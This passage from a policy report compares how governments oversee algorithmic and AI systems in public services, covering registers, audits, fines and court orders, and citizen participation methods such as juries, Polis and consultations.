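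China's October 2025 guidelines on large models in government set no fines and create no new rights for residents. However, under the country's data protection law, people can demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them, and refuse decisions made by a computer alone. If a public body breaks that law, a higher authority can order it to correct the problem and discipline the officials responsible.

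| | Main rules | Who assesses the system | What an affected person can demand | What the agency risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Supplier, then agency | Notice, an explanation, a complaint to the regulator | A fine, if its country allows one |
| US federal government | Budget office memos | Agency | Human review or an appeal in high-impact cases | Having to stop using the system, unless it grants itself a waiver |
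| Canadian federal government | Treasury Board directive | Agency, with outside review from level 2 | Notice, an explanation, a way to challenge the decision | Measures within government |
| China | Guidelines and data protection law | Agency | An explanation, and refusal of fully automated decisions | Orders and discipline from above |

In all four jurisdictions, the agency or its supplier does most of the assessing. The EU has the largest penalties on paper, but it is the only one whose main rules for these systems haven't taken effect. Prabhakar and colleagues, who compare eight jurisdictions, caution that a written commitment does not prove compliance.

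### How complete the registers are

Keeping a public register is the easiest of these duties for outsiders to check. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) found 83 repositories of public algorithms worldwide. The number of registers matters less than the share of systems in use that they list.

In 2024 Britain made the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a standard form for describing algorithmic tools, compulsory for central government departments. Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* cites a Guardian report from late that year that many departments had failed to list their tools. In May 2025 Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* counted 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, so years of voluntary disclosure had produced only about six. By April 2026 there were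 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.

Requiring records clearly worked better than encouraging them, but the 125 records could cover nearly all of the tools or only a small fraction. The government met its promise to publish a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. That promise did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments, or tools that nobody had identified. Outside researchers could estimate coverage by finding tools in contract notices and news reports, then checking how many have a record. If they found 40 tools and 28 had records, coverage would be roughly 70%, or lower if unpublicised tools are less likely to have a record.

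In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks public spending, reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these, about 22, were in the national algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Registration was not a legal duty at the time, and the 5% figure is out of date because the register has grown a lot since then. The finding is still a warning that a register with many entries can omit most of the systems it is meant to cover.

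Elsewhere, gaps in public registers are visible without an audit. News From The States reports that 13 New York State agencies listed just 19 programs in the state's AI inventory, from Google Translate to companion robots for older people, while New York City listed 86 tools. The state and city use different definitions, but it seems unlikely that the state uses less than a quarter as many tools as the city.

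Australia requires agencies to publish a statement about how they use AI. Researchers found 110 statements but none for 30 other bodies that might be covered, and some of the statements met the rules without telling the public anything useful. According to Open Forum, agencies that ignore the requirement face no penalty. In March 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets Australia's government technology policy, announced a central register of the statements, which will at least make missing ones easier to notice.

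Even a complete register would record only what the agency believes about its system, and the GovAI fact sheets showed that suppliers may tell the agency very little. It is also unclear whether citizens read the entries. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 the British government analysed its published records to see how well they improve public understanding and trust. Such an analysis can show whether the records are clear. To find out whether they affect what claimants do, the government could link to the record in half of its decision letters and compare how many people in each group ask questions or appeal.

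### Audits, fines and court orders

The Dutch also have more experience than most countries in enforcing rules against their own agencies. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system that combined government databases to look for welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for its handling of personal data in the childcare benefits scandal. In 2022 the Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed basic requirements.

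All of this happened under audit, privacy and human rights law, before the AI Act existed or before its relevant parts applied. Europe's postponement of the deadline therefore harms claimants less than it appears to, if somebody has the money and patience to use the older laws.

Fining an agency also has limits. Taxpayers paid the fine, which came to about €79 for each of the nearly 35,000 parents, and the parents received none of it. A fine that size might embarrass a minister, but an order to stop using a system, like the one against SyRI, protects people more directly.

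### How much power participation gives

Legal remedies mostly help people after a decision has gone wrong. Citizens can also participate earlier, in ways that range from clicking through a prototype to voting to reject a project.

| Method | Who takes part | The most it can do | Can the agency go ahead anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User testing | People the agency recruits | Reveal faults in the design | Yes |
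| Online consultation | Anyone who turns up | Put an issue on the agenda | Yes |
| Advisory council | Appointed members, often from affected groups | Object formally | Yes |
| Citizens' jury | A small group, chosen partly by lot, that hears evidence | Recommend a decision | Yes, unless it promised otherwise |
| Complaint body | Anyone affected, one case at a time | Investigate, and sometimes order a remedy | Depends on the body's powers |
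| Approval vote | Elected councillors or all voters | Refuse the project | No |

User testing is among the weakest forms of participation, but it can be very useful. A ten-minute test can show that someone can't find the appeal button, and the agency has good reason to fix that. Testing can't help people who think the system shouldn't exist, as Amsterdam's claimants' council thought of Smart Check.

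Complaint bodies vary enormously. A tribunal can overturn a decision, while an ombudsman usually only recommends a remedy.

Approval votes have the most power, but they don't necessarily protect the people a system affects most. Several American cities require elected councillors to approve surveillance technology before their police can use it. In March 2024, about 54% of San Francisco voters backed a ballot measure that relaxed such a rule, letting police use new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it. The people whom police watch most closely are a minority of voters, as are welfare claimants.

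### Participation compared with the later decision

The clearest test of a citizens' panel is whether the government did what it recommended. Three cases allow at least a rough comparison.

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, asking for volunteers to discuss online fraud, including advertisements that used AI to fake celebrities' faces. It picked about 450 people to reflect the population, and they met online in groups of about ten. According to the ministry, a large majority wanted platforms to verify advertisers and to share liability for victims' losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included both measures.

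The match is impressive, but fraud was already unpopular and the government already wanted to act. The panel may have made the law easier to pass without changing what was in it.

Britain's data protection regulator helped commission two citizens' juries in 2019, in Coventry and Manchester. Each had 18 members, recruited to resemble the local population. They spent five days considering whether AI decisions should come with explanations if that made them less accurate. The juries preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys, but gave explanations at least as much weight for recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator's guidance, published in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, likewise advised organisations to fit the explanation to the context. The juries quite plausibly influenced this guidance, since the regulator wanted their views for it, though organisations are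 not bound to follow it.

The third case concerns climate policy rather than AI, but it was larger and its result was more discouraging. France chose 150 people by lot for a convention, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". The members made 149 proposals. In early 2021 they rated how well the government had taken their work into account, and the average score was 3.3 out of 10.

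The Taiwanese and British organisers asked narrow questions and were ready to act on the answers, while the French convention made expensive proposals across the whole economy. So panels may have more influence when the changes at stake are small. An agency could easily test a panel's influence by writing down its own preferred option before the panel meets and publishing it afterwards. If the final decision was closer to the panel's view than to the agency's original plan, the panel probably influenced it.

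### Audrey Tang's proposal for New York

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has proposed a different use of AI in New York. In *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, Tang (2026) describes phoning the city's 311 line with a question about an application for a city identity card. The operator found a Mandarin interpreter, but 311 had no category for such requests and could only forward the question as feedback, with a reply due in 14 business days. Somebody at the city knew the answer, but Tang had no way to reach them, and the card arrived before the reply was due.

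Tang concludes that AI should connect residents with the worker responsible for their problem instead of replacing that worker. This is almost the reverse of MyCity's chatbot, and it avoids confident wrong answers about the law. But the worker needs time to take the calls. If the city adds the tool without adding staff, residents will wait for the department instead of for 311. A pilot should therefore measure how many people got an answer and how long it took, not how many the tool transferred.

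The proposal's first step is to listen to residents systematically. Mayor Zohran Mamdani set up an Office of Mass Engagement in January 2026 and asked the public to judge it by "whether engagement changes outcomes". Tang argues that the office has mainly mobilised people behind the mayor's priorities, and suggests a tool like Polis, which Taiwan used when ride-sharing divided the public.

Polis shows each participant short statements by other people, and they can agree, disagree or pass. It has no reply button, so participants have little to gain from insults. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. One of its measures multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose 800 people are in one group and 200 in another. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one has 76% support overall, but scores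 only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 65% support in both groups scores higher, at 0.42. For a service that a minority depends on, this is an advantage over counting total votes, as long as the minority takes part and votes differently enough for the software to identify it as a group.

In Taiwan, the proposals then went through stakeholder discussions and ordinary rulemaking, so Polis influenced the agenda but officials still made the decisions. New York's version would presumably have the same power as any other online consultation.

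California is trying something similar on a larger scale. In May 2026 the Governor's Office invited all residents to discuss AI policy on a state platform (*Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). The state uses AI to turn their comments into policy recommendations, according to GovTech's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*. Tang has said that a live deliberation would follow in the summer, and that a bill in the legislature would make the programme permanent. Permanence would help, because the programme could otherwise end when the governor leaves office. The state should also let participants check whether the AI's summary includes their views, because whoever controls the summary determines much of the result.

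### Objections and replies

Eric Gordon, who has spent nearly two decades helping local governments consult residents, doubts that collecting more opinions will help. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026), he writes that once governments have people's views, "they are not inclined to do anything with it". Officials get political credit for holding a meeting but very little for analysing the results, and they fear that listening will commit them to more than they can deliver. AI makes the analysis cheaper but doesn't change those incentives. A duty to publish a reply to each recommendation, with reasons for any refusal, might change them a little.

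Many consultations also come too late. Amsterdam's claimants' council gave its advice only after about three years of work on Smart Check, when stopping would have meant admitting that the money was wasted. The best remedy is to tie participation to a decision that hasn't been made yet. For example, a city could withhold the budget for a tender until a panel has reported on what the system is for.

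Cost is a weaker objection to citizen juries for large projects than for small ones. Paying 24 jurors €150 a day for four days would cost €14,400. If organisers, experts and rooms brought the total to €60,000, the jury would cost about 11% of what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check. Such a jury would make little sense for a chatbot that costs $50,000 a year, where a few afternoons of user testing would be more suitable.

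Panels can be unrepresentative even when organisers draw names by lot. If a fifth of the population claims benefits, a random jury of 24 will have about five claimants on average, but it has roughly a one in nine chance of having two or fewer. The other 19 members can easily outvote even five claimants. For a welfare system, it would be fairer to reserve half the seats for claimants and report their views separately, because Dong and colleagues found that other people misjudge what claimants will accept. People who are ill or caring for someone may also need payment, transport or a way to join from home.

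A newer problem with open consultations is that some participants may be fake. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an episode in Southern California involving at least 20,000 AI-generated public comments. A state senator, Christopher Cabaldon, has introduced a bill under which AI systems would not count as a "person" or "member of the public" in the state's laws on public records and open meetings. The bill would settle their status under those laws but wouldn't help officials identify fake comments. Inviting people at random, as Taiwan did, is a stronger defence because generating comments doesn't get anyone an invitation.
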